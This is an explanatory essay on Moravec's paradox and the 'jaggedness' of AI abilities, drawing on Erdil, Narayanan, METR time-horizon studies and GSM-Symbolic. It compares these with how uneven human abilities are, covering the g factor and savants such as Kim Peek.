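# Moravec's paradox and whether human intelligence is also jagged

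## What did Moravec and Minsky observe, and how did they explain it?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, but struggle with ones people find easy, such as seeing and walking. It is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" in checkers or on an intelligence test, but that getting them to see and move about as well as a one-year-old is hard and perhaps impossible.

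Chess shows the contrast. A human player may spend an hour deciding on a move but gives no thought to how to pick up the knight. Arvind Narayanan (2026), who doubts that the paradox holds in general, points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that for anyone building a robot to beat grandmasters, moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves. Arithmetic is another example. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and had 707 digits in 1873, but every digit past the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

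### What early AI could and could not do

The observation grew out of disappointed hopes for AI. Moravec recalls in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play a good game of checkers. That year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Since programs had managed hard tasks so quickly, vision and common sense would presumably follow.

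In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec writes that the reasoning programs performed "about as well and about as fast as college freshmen", while the best robot programs took hours to find a few blocks on a table and pick them up. Often the robot programs failed completely and did worse than a six-month-old baby. The hard part was getting hold of the blocks, since STRIPS, a planning program of that period, could work out what order to stack them in.

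Progress in the rest of the decade was lopsided in the same way. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) says that Arthur Samuel's checkers program occasionally beat champions and that chess programs played at a good amateur level. By then researchers had put thousands of person-years into AI, including attempts to understand speech and interpret camera images, but human performance in most areas seemed to Moravec as elusive as ever. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the field's first thirty-five years with the line "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

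Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, traced part of the trouble to what researchers had meant by intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he wrote that they had equated it with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", which meant chess, symbolic integration, theorem proving and algebra word problems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room, because a four-year-old does both without trying. In the 1980s Brooks set out to build robots with sensing and action but no reasoning layer, an approach he named Nouvelle AI. Moravec's version leaves out that the early successes came on problems a particular group of people had picked, for reasons of taste and prestige as much as anything, so the order in which problems were solved partly reflects the order in which researchers attempted them.

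Allen Newell, who had written some of the first reasoning programs with Simon, denied that there was a pattern to explain. He called the idea a "myth" in a 1983 chapter on the history of AI. *Mind Children* came out five years later, so the claim must already have been circulating widely enough for a leading figure to deny it. In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that Newell, Simon, John McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" about how to reach full intelligence.

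### Jaggedness and general intelligence

People discussing present-day AI, especially language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), use a newer word, "jaggedness", for a related phenomenon. A system is jagged if it performs well on some tasks and poorly on others that an observer expected to be no harder. The definition has to include the observer because without some expectation about which tasks belong together, we would only have a list of scores.

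General intelligence is the ability to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Writers disagree about how wide the range must be and whether learning new tasks is the core of it. This disagreement matters when critics cite jaggedness as evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

The paradox is a stronger claim than jaggedness because it predicts that the tasks people do without effort will be the hard ones for machines. Jaggedness only means that a system's abilities are uneven, in any pattern. If a model solves one competition geometry problem and fails another that students find equally difficult, its performance is jagged, but the paradox doesn't apply. A robot that plans a route well and then trips on the doorstep is an example of both.

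### Moravec's evolutionary explanation

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection shaped the biological machinery behind every human skill and tends to keep improvements, so older skills have had more time to accumulate them. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and Moravec writes of a billion years of experience in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. He estimates that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

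Moravec concludes from this that abstract reasoning is easier to build into a machine than perception and movement. Catching a ball takes an enormous amount of computation, which the older parts of the brain perform without our noticing, and an engineer who wants a robot to catch a ball has to supply all of it. The newer parts do rather little computation when we work through a proof, and do it badly, so an engineer can match or beat them with little computation. "We are all prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas", Moravec writes, whereas abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult" and seems hard only because we are bad at it.

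He also estimated the amount of hidden computation. Scaling up from an estimate for the retina, he calculated in 1988 that emulating a whole brain would take about ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, the work of ten thousand Cray supercomputers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers, and predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power in the 2020s. If he was right, perception was out of reach because it needed more computation than anyone could afford, and the paradox would disappear as computation got cheaper.

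Moravec's argument is weak where it infers a skill's difficulty from its age. Time gives selection an opportunity to improve a skill, but even an ancient skill can have been under little selection pressure. His idea that reasoning is a veneer over older knowledge also raises a problem. If reasoning works only because that knowledge supports it, a program that reasons without the support may not be doing what people do when they reason. Narayanan uses this point to challenge the whole explanation.

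### Minsky on what we fail to notice

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, approached the question through introspection. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best", he wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986). We notice simple processes that go wrong more than complicated ones that work smoothly.

The argument is that people judge a task's difficulty largely by how much effort they feel while doing it, and they feel effort when a process needs deliberate attention. The processes the mind performs best don't need that attention, so people rate them as easy, however much processing they involve. For example, someone adding up a restaurant bill can report each step, including the digit carried, but when they recognise a friend across the room, they can report only that it was the friend.

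This mattered in practice during the decades when programmers wrote AI by hand, because they could only write down steps that somebody could state. People could state the steps of long addition and the rules of chess, but not the procedure for recognising a face. A program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the procedure, so that obstacle goes away, even though people's intuitions about difficulty remain as wrong as before.

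Moravec's and Minsky's explanations are compatible because Moravec explains why vision is hard for a machine, while Minsky explains why this surprised people who had been using their eyes all their lives. Neither gives a way to measure how much hidden work a given skill involves, apart from Moravec's rough total for the brain.

### Erdil's refinement

The most developed recent version comes from Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Erdil presents it as speculative. He thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's evolutionary age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for computers. His counterexample is basic communication, which is very old, yet computers exchange information with one another far faster than any human can.

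So he requires a skill to meet two conditions. First, it must be old, because selection is slow. Even in a laboratory where antibiotic resistance is about as valuable as a trait can be, bacteria may need hundreds of generations before the resistant ones predominate. Second, doing it better must have greatly improved survival and reproduction for much of that time. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication fails the second, because a gifted communicator gains little when the rest of the species communicates badly. The reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first.

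Erdil uses an argument about storage to work out what all that selection improved. The brain has around 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. If each connection's strength takes one byte to record, the total is 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil gives as 400 megabytes. That figure looks too low. A base pair can take four values, which is two bits, so 3 billion of them come to 750 megabytes. (One bit each would give 375 megabytes, close to his number.) The argument still holds, because even at 750 megabytes the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

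Evolution therefore cannot have stored finished skills in the way that training stores them in the connection strengths of an artificial neural network. Erdil concludes that it could tune the brain's design, its learning rule, and some basic instincts, and that each brain learns the rest in its own lifetime. This fits poorly with a literal reading of Moravec's phrase about a billion years of experience encoded in the brain. But the argument has limits, because a short set of wiring rules can generate a lot of structure, and a foal walks within hours of birth, with very little time to learn.

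If the brain trains itself during life, one can ask how much computation the training takes. Erdil counts each firing of a synapse as roughly one multiplication and one addition, and takes each synapse to fire between 1 and 100 times a second on average. In the notation where 1e14 means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, the sum runs:

- 1e14 synapses, firing 1 to 100 times a second, perform 1e14 to 1e16 operations a second.
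- Thirty years contain about 950 million seconds, or roughly 1e9.
- Multiplying the two gives 1e23 to 1e25 operations by the age of thirty.

The hundredfold range comes entirely from the firing rate. Counting each firing as one operation is a modelling choice, and if a synapse does more than that, both ends of the range move up. Even the low end of the rate is ten times Moravec's 1988 figure.

The estimate matters because Erdil treats performance as the product of computation, data and algorithms. By his reckoning, the leading AI systems of late 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain on computation and had seen far more data. If their algorithms had also been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They were not superhuman, so the brain must have had better algorithms for at least some tasks. It plainly did not have better ones for every task, since a language model could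 read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them reasonably well. On this reading, Moravec's paradox indicates that the brain's advantage lies in the old skills that were under the strongest natural selection.

Erdil answers Minsky's question of why people misjudge difficulty by pointing to variation between people rather than to introspection. Strong selection on an ability leaves people much alike in it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, whereas he thinks genetic differences could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the median person, or than they are themselves. A grandmaster would easily beat almost anyone at chess, but almost everyone can walk across a room, so chess seems harder than walking. Erdil instead ranks muscle control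 as harder than language, and language as harder than chess.

The gap between people may reflect practice and have little to do with selection, since everybody practises walking and hardly anybody practises chess. Erdil allows for this by comparing people with equal training time, and he offers the gap as one of several signals of what AI will automate first. But the comparison is hard to make, because no group of adults has spent as few hours walking as the average person has spent playing chess.

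## Does the paradox predict what AI finds hard?

Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox doesn't predict which tasks are hard for AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argues that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting one against the other. If the paradox held, the points would slope downwards. The sample is hard to choose because AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks they find interesting, and those tend to be the ones where people and machines differ.

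### Which tasks get counted

Many tasks are easy for both people and machines. Programmers routinely write code that measures the brightness of a photo or plays tic-tac-toe, and nobody remarks on it. Other tasks are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. These rarely come up either, because researchers make so little progress on them. That leaves tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, like playing soccer, and the reverse, like searching the web. Researchers like problems such as soccer because they know a solution exists, and companies invest in tools such as web search because they make people more productive.

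Some invented numbers show what this does to the evidence. Suppose there are 100 tasks in the world:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 40 | 10 |
| **Hard for people** | 10 | 40 |

People and machines each find half of these tasks hard, so the correlation is the share of tasks on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, or 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If researchers ignore the 80 tasks on which they agree, only the 20 disagreements remain, and the correlation is −1. A weaker filter can also make the correlation negative. If researchers still discuss 5 of the 40 tasks that are hard for both and 5 of the 40 that are easy for both, they have 10 agreements and 20 disagreements, and the correlation is about −0.33.

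So the familiar examples would look the same whether or not the paradox held in general. But this doesn't show that the true correlation is positive. There is no agreed list of all tasks, and adding trivial ones raises the figure. Erdil also expects an underlying positive correlation, but for a different reason. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, and that the resemblance is hidden because natural selection has optimized some human abilities more than others.

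### Reasoning, vision and the evolutionary explanation

Narayanan also doubts Moravec's evolutionary explanation, because abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. Early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, where people could write down all the rules, and they failed quickly on real problems. Reasoning outside those domains needs common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves say is hard for machines.

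Narayanan's counterexample is computer vision. People often cited it as an example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, sharply improved the recognition of objects in photographs. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but lacked the graphics processors to run them. This history counts against using the paradox as a forecast, and Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as abruptly. It counts less against Moravec, who had said that progress in perception depended on cheaper computation.

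Narayanan also wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Some results since then count against him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and very unlikely to be found by brute force.

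Mathematics is a special case, though, because a proof or a counterexample can be checked. Narayanan had suggested that the lack of such checks limits reasoning in other fields, since an AI can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good.

Evidence from less checkable research is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding as follows: progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

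Later that month METR tried models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "unsolved" is now wrong for much of mathematics, but still looks about right for deciding what is worth studying.

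### Erdil's forecasts, two years on

In December 2024 Erdil used his version of the paradox to forecast which work AI would automate first. He listed abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (novels, music, digital images), and parts of senior management. He expected the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later because it takes dexterity. He thought teachers and pharmacists lacked this protection, even though they work in person.

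This order has held up well so far. The two conjectures are evidence for it in mathematics. In software, progress has been faster than even people who study it professionally expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that the best model could complete half the time. The record then was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24. Within weeks a new model had reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66.

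On art, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who criticizes much of what companies say about AI, acknowledges in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI has produced prizewinning pictures and chart-topping songs. Erdil's prediction about management is harder to check, because it was mainly that AI would make managers more productive, and no clear event would show whether that had happened.

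Lee (2026) writes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that developers know how to train robots to run, jump and dance, but not to fold a T-shirt or paint a wall. He and many robotics experts doubt that general-purpose robots will be ready for wide commercial use in the next few years.

I would not give the evolutionary theory much credit for this score. By the end of 2024, language models were already writing working code and robots were still clumsy, so anyone could have produced the same ranking by extrapolating from that. Erdil also considered how much training data was available for each job, which has nothing to do with natural selection.

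The order in which robots learned physical skills is a better test, and the theory predicts it badly. Walking is a far older skill than using tools, so if age made a skill hard to build, walking should have come later. But robots learned to walk before they learned to hammer.

Driving is also a problem for Erdil's view that any job with high demands on perception and movement would be difficult to automate. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, they had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In Erdil's defence, driving takes a lot of perception but very little dexterity, because the car only has to steer, accelerate and brake.

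According to the same report, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11 after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The company then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The problem looks more like a failure to understand why the patrol cars were there, which a human driver would grasp immediately, than a failure to see them.

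### Longer tasks are harder for models too

The crudest reading of the paradox is that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. METR's work on software tests this fairly directly. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and times the successful attempts. AI agents then try the same tasks several times. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

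Models do worse on tasks that take people longer, the opposite of what the crude reading predicts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Even with this rapid improvement, the tasks that take people longest are generally the last ones models manage.

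Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a curve relating how long a task takes humans to how hard it is for AI, and let the curve go flat wherever human time made no difference. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose strongly with human time outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

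Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a tedious job can take hours without being hard. METR partly addresses this by leaving out work that splits easily into independent pieces. For example, it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The comparison looks different across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The data were noisy and the models are now old, but the gap fits Moravec's paradox, because people find a button on a screen without effort. Nguyen and Fithian also cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding video and another on a broad range of paid work.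 The paradox may describe some differences between domains, even though the order within software is the reverse of what it predicts.

Within software, the time a task takes people also leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length therefore determined the outcome on most of these tasks.

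### Failures on near-identical tasks

The paradox doesn't address AI's uneven performance on nearly identical tasks. Mitchell complains in The Yale Review that among humans "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", while for AI it often can't.

Her main example is an experiment by researchers at Apple, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates with slots for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them. A system that had mastered the method should score about the same on every version. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12% for one small model, Gemma2-9B, and around 15% for another, Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than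 changing the names did.

Models also tended to score higher on the original questions than on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. But for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, the difference was negligible.

Adding a detail that sounds relevant but isn't had a bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, and the smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on such problems. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, declined significantly. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the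 same question without the irrelevant detail generally didn't restore its score.

They concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not really reason. Qu and Gomes (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, which examined the internal workings of Llama-3.3-70B. They found that the model solves a problem in stages: it strips away the story, chooses the operations, puts in the numbers and calculates. Irrelevant detail disrupts the choice of operations. By strengthening a small set of the model's internal components, they corrected about half of the failures without retraining. On this account, a model that subtracts the small kiwis is still working through the problem in stages but has chosen the wrong operation.

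It is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still make this mistake. Qu and Gomes studied open models from 2024. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added between one and four irrelevant details to school problems in Bangla and found that neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor DeepSeek V3 handled them reliably. Those models are no longer at the frontier, and working in Bangla may have made the task harder for them. The Apple scores are evidence about the models of 2024, and it would be a mistake to use them to describe systems that now settle open conjectures.

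### Why models are uneven

A toy experiment shows how this type of failure can arise. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each solution began from a random arrangement, and the model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. But when given a puzzle one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a puzzle that was already solved. In both cases, it had given its first wrong move a probability of over 97%.

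The model was bad at easy puzzles because its training data contained hardly any. Random puzzles are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would be expected to include less than one that easy. Evolution doesn't explain this result, even though it resembles Moravec's paradox in that a six-year-old could finish the puzzle the model couldn't solve.

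Lee offers a larger-scale explanation from robotics. Engineers often train a robot in a simulation, where it can practise for the equivalent of years in a few hours. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk this way, and the skill carried over to the real machine without changes. Walking carries over because the floor stays put whatever the robot does. But a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated friction can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails on a real hammer. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the *sim-to-real gap*.

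Lee argues that the same gap explains which office work AI does well. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run elsewhere. Mathematics has become similar thanks to Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Most other professions involve dealing with people, and nobody can simulate people well enough to train AI for that work. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer.

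The contrast between tests and real work also fits the paradox. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark with those OpenAI and Google reported from their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

I think how easily a skill can be simulated and checked predicts AI's difficulties better than the skill's age does. It correctly puts walking before hammering and mathematics before law, and it is consistent with Waymo's slow progress over more than 15 years of testing on public roads. But it doesn't explain why models fail the kiwi problem, since grade-school arithmetic is very easy to simulate and check. Bhatia's kind of explanation fits better there, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest something similar. They think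 the problems in the training data probably contained only the information needed to solve them, so the models learned to use every number they were given. They doubt that training on problems with useless details would fix this, which could be tested by training a model on one sort of useless detail and testing it on another.

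## How uneven are human abilities?

People often respond to examples like the kiwi problem by saying that human abilities are uneven too. That can mean that one person is much better at some tasks than at others, that people differ in what they are good at, or that the whole species is good at only a small part of what a mind could conceivably do. The evidence for each claim is different, though people often conflate them.

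### How far one person's scores spread

Psychologists measure how uneven a person's abilities are by giving that person several tests and comparing the scores. *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults* (Buczylowska and Petermann, 2018) reports results for 444 adults in Germany aged 18 to 99. Each took six short tests of planning and flexible thinking, such as finding a way through paper mazes, listing words that begin with a given letter, and answering questions about safety at home. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and subtracted each person's lowest from their highest, a measure that David Schretlen and colleagues had used in 2003.

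The average gap was two standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. Someone with the average gap might beat 84% of people on one test and only 16% on another. After adjusting for age, Buczylowska and Petermann found that 15% of participants had a gap of more than three standard deviations, while only 4% had a gap of one or less. Just over half scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one test.

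So an even profile is rare, even among healthy people taking fairly similar tests. But anyone who takes several tests will score higher on some than others, partly by luck, and the gap between best and worst grows with the number of tests. If six scores were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, the average gap would be about 2.5 standard deviations. The German tests had an average correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which lowers the expected gap to about 2.2. The observed gap is therefore about what we would expect from tests this weakly related.

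### The positive correlation of abilities

Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. John Carroll later reanalyzed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in all of them, including studies by researchers who had reported no general factor (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). The shared part, which psychologists call the g factor, accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40–60%.

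Suppose 100 people take a vocabulary test and a visual puzzle test. If g accounts for 40% of the variation in each, and the tests have nothing else in common, the scores will correlate at 0.4. About 32 of the 50 people in the top half for vocabulary will also be in the top half for puzzles, compared with 25 if the tests were unrelated. A person's vocabulary score therefore helps to predict their puzzle score, but about 18 of those 50 people will be in the bottom half for puzzles.

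Only part of the 60% of variation that g doesn't account for reflects real unevenness. Some people are particularly good at memory tasks, at working fast, or at one specific test. The rest of the variation is measurement error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

Nobody knows what causes the correlation. Many psychologists interpret g as a general mental ability that improves performance on every test. Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlation could arise without such an ability, so the correlation alone can't prove that one exists. If each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them, their scores will correlate even if no process contributes to every test.

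A person's profile also changes with age. Vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady into old age, while speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline, so the difference between what someone knows and how fast they can work out something new tends to widen. In the German tests, however, which mostly required active thinking, people aged 75 and over had the smallest gaps. This fits Deary and colleagues' observation that the abilities most sensitive to age tend to decline together.

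### Savants

People also differ in what they are weakest at. Among the 65 people in the German study with gaps above three standard deviations, planning was the most common weakest test, but only 26% did worst on it. Each of the other five tests was the weakest for at least one of them.

The extreme case is savants, people who have a cognitive or developmental disability and at least one skill far above the population average. One of the best known was Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*. According to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, he had learned 9,000 books by heart, could read a page in eight to ten seconds, and knew every area code and zip code in the United States. But he couldn't button his clothes or explain many common proverbs, and when his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair. His IQ in a 1988 test was 87, but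 some subtest scores were in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability. The examiners concluded that the overall score didn't validly describe his ability.

Peek could also name the day of the week for a given date, a skill called calendar calculation. When an interviewer mentioned being born on March 31, 1956, Peek said in less than a second that it was a Saturday on Easter weekend.

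The arithmetic behind calendar calculation is fairly simple. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a February 29 comes in between. March 31 was a Saturday in 1956, so it was a Sunday in 1957. By 1984 it had moved forward 28 days for the years since 1956 and 7 for the leap days, exactly five weeks, so it was a Saturday again. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* suggests that savants learn these patterns from seeing a limited number of calendars, without using an explicit rule. They can also list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday of a date.

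The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who co-wrote the article on Peek, argues in *Savant Syndrome* (2013) that some savants know things they never learned, and that they must have inherited this knowledge through "genetic memory". Calendars are a poor example for his theory because the modern calendar dates from 1582, and there is no known way for its rules to have entered anyone's genes. Learning from exposure is much more plausible.

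Treffert estimates that about one in ten autistic people has savant skills, compared with about one in 1,400 people with an intellectual disability or another disorder of the central nervous system, and that about half of all savants are autistic. Savant skills are usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, or mechanical and spatial tasks, and always come with an exceptional memory for the subject.

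Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* that these rates depend on what counts as a savant skill. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* gives a range of 10–30% for exceptional abilities among autistic people. According to Treffert, the most common type of savant has "splinter skills", such as memorising license plates or train schedules. These skills stand out against the person's other abilities but may not be unusual in the wider population, so a stricter definition would give a lower rate.

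The music theorist Joseph Straus (2014) rejects the category of savant. In *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, he objects that it treats a skill as something a person has in spite of a general deficiency. He thinks the skill comes from autism itself, which often involves close attention to detail and an intense interest in one subject. Other people notice the interest, and call it savantism, only when the person is very good at something the culture values, such as music. Straus would rather describe savants as "autistic people who are good at things".

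He also thinks that admirers have exaggerated the contrast. Thomas Wiggins, a pianist born into slavery who toured in the nineteenth century as "Blind Tom", had expert teachers throughout his career and practised hard, but he was famous for playing without any training, a legend that made money for his managers. Treffert writes that another blind pianist, Leslie Lemke, played Tchaikovsky's First Piano Concerto flawlessly at 14 after hearing it once. Straus studied recordings of Lemke and found good but unexceptional technique, an unusually good but imperfect memory, and apparently no piece longer than a few minutes.

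Straus's explanation works less well for Peek, who had no diagnosis of autism. Even where Straus is right about the cause of a skill, the person's abilities are still very uneven.

Savants are exceptions to the positive correlation between abilities, because people who do badly on most mental tests usually do badly at arithmetic and music too. If g accounts for 40% of the variation in a skill and the rest follows a bell curve, someone two standard deviations below average in g (an IQ of about 70) has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of being at least two standard deviations above average in that skill. The chance of standing out in at least one skill is higher, because there are many skills. Even so, intense practice or unusual brain development is a more likely explanation for savants than ordinary variation. Peek, for example, was born without the corpus callosum, which normally connects the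 two halves of the brain, although some people who lack it have no detectable problems.

Treffert sees savants as strong evidence that people have several separate intelligences. Savants do show that one ability can be far stronger than a person's others. But they are rare, and a correlation of 0.4 allows for exceptions, so they don't refute what Carroll found in hundreds of studies of other people.

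### What the whole species is bad at

Mental tests can't reveal a weakness that everyone shares, because they compare people with one another. Someone who scores average on every test has a perfectly even profile, although they can recognise faces instantly but can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their head. To find weaknesses shared by the whole species, we need to compare people with something other than people.

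Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence isn't general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen. Many people think no one has ever played chess better, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good only by human standards. The best programs play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. On this view, humans in general are bad at chess, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

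AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginner chess players at a rating of around 800 and the world champion at 2800. This range is very wide, since a player rated 400 points higher can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Programs took roughly forty years to improve from 1300 to 2800, and they now play above that level, so the human range doesn't cover the full range of chess skill.

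Goldfeder and colleagues go too far in saying that Carlsen isn't "objectively" good. A computer is still a relative standard, and a stronger program could make today's best programs look bad too. But the comparison shows that even the best human player falls well short of what is possible, which nobody could have learned by watching people play each other.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make the broader claim that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is also true of everything else. For example, suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. No person or machine could learn more than a minute fraction of them, and nearly all are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn.

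People do some useful things badly. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that people read and do arithmetic slowly, forget quickly, and can't do two things at once when both require deliberate thought. They also point out that people can't sense electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and that most human plans would fail immediately in the deep sea.

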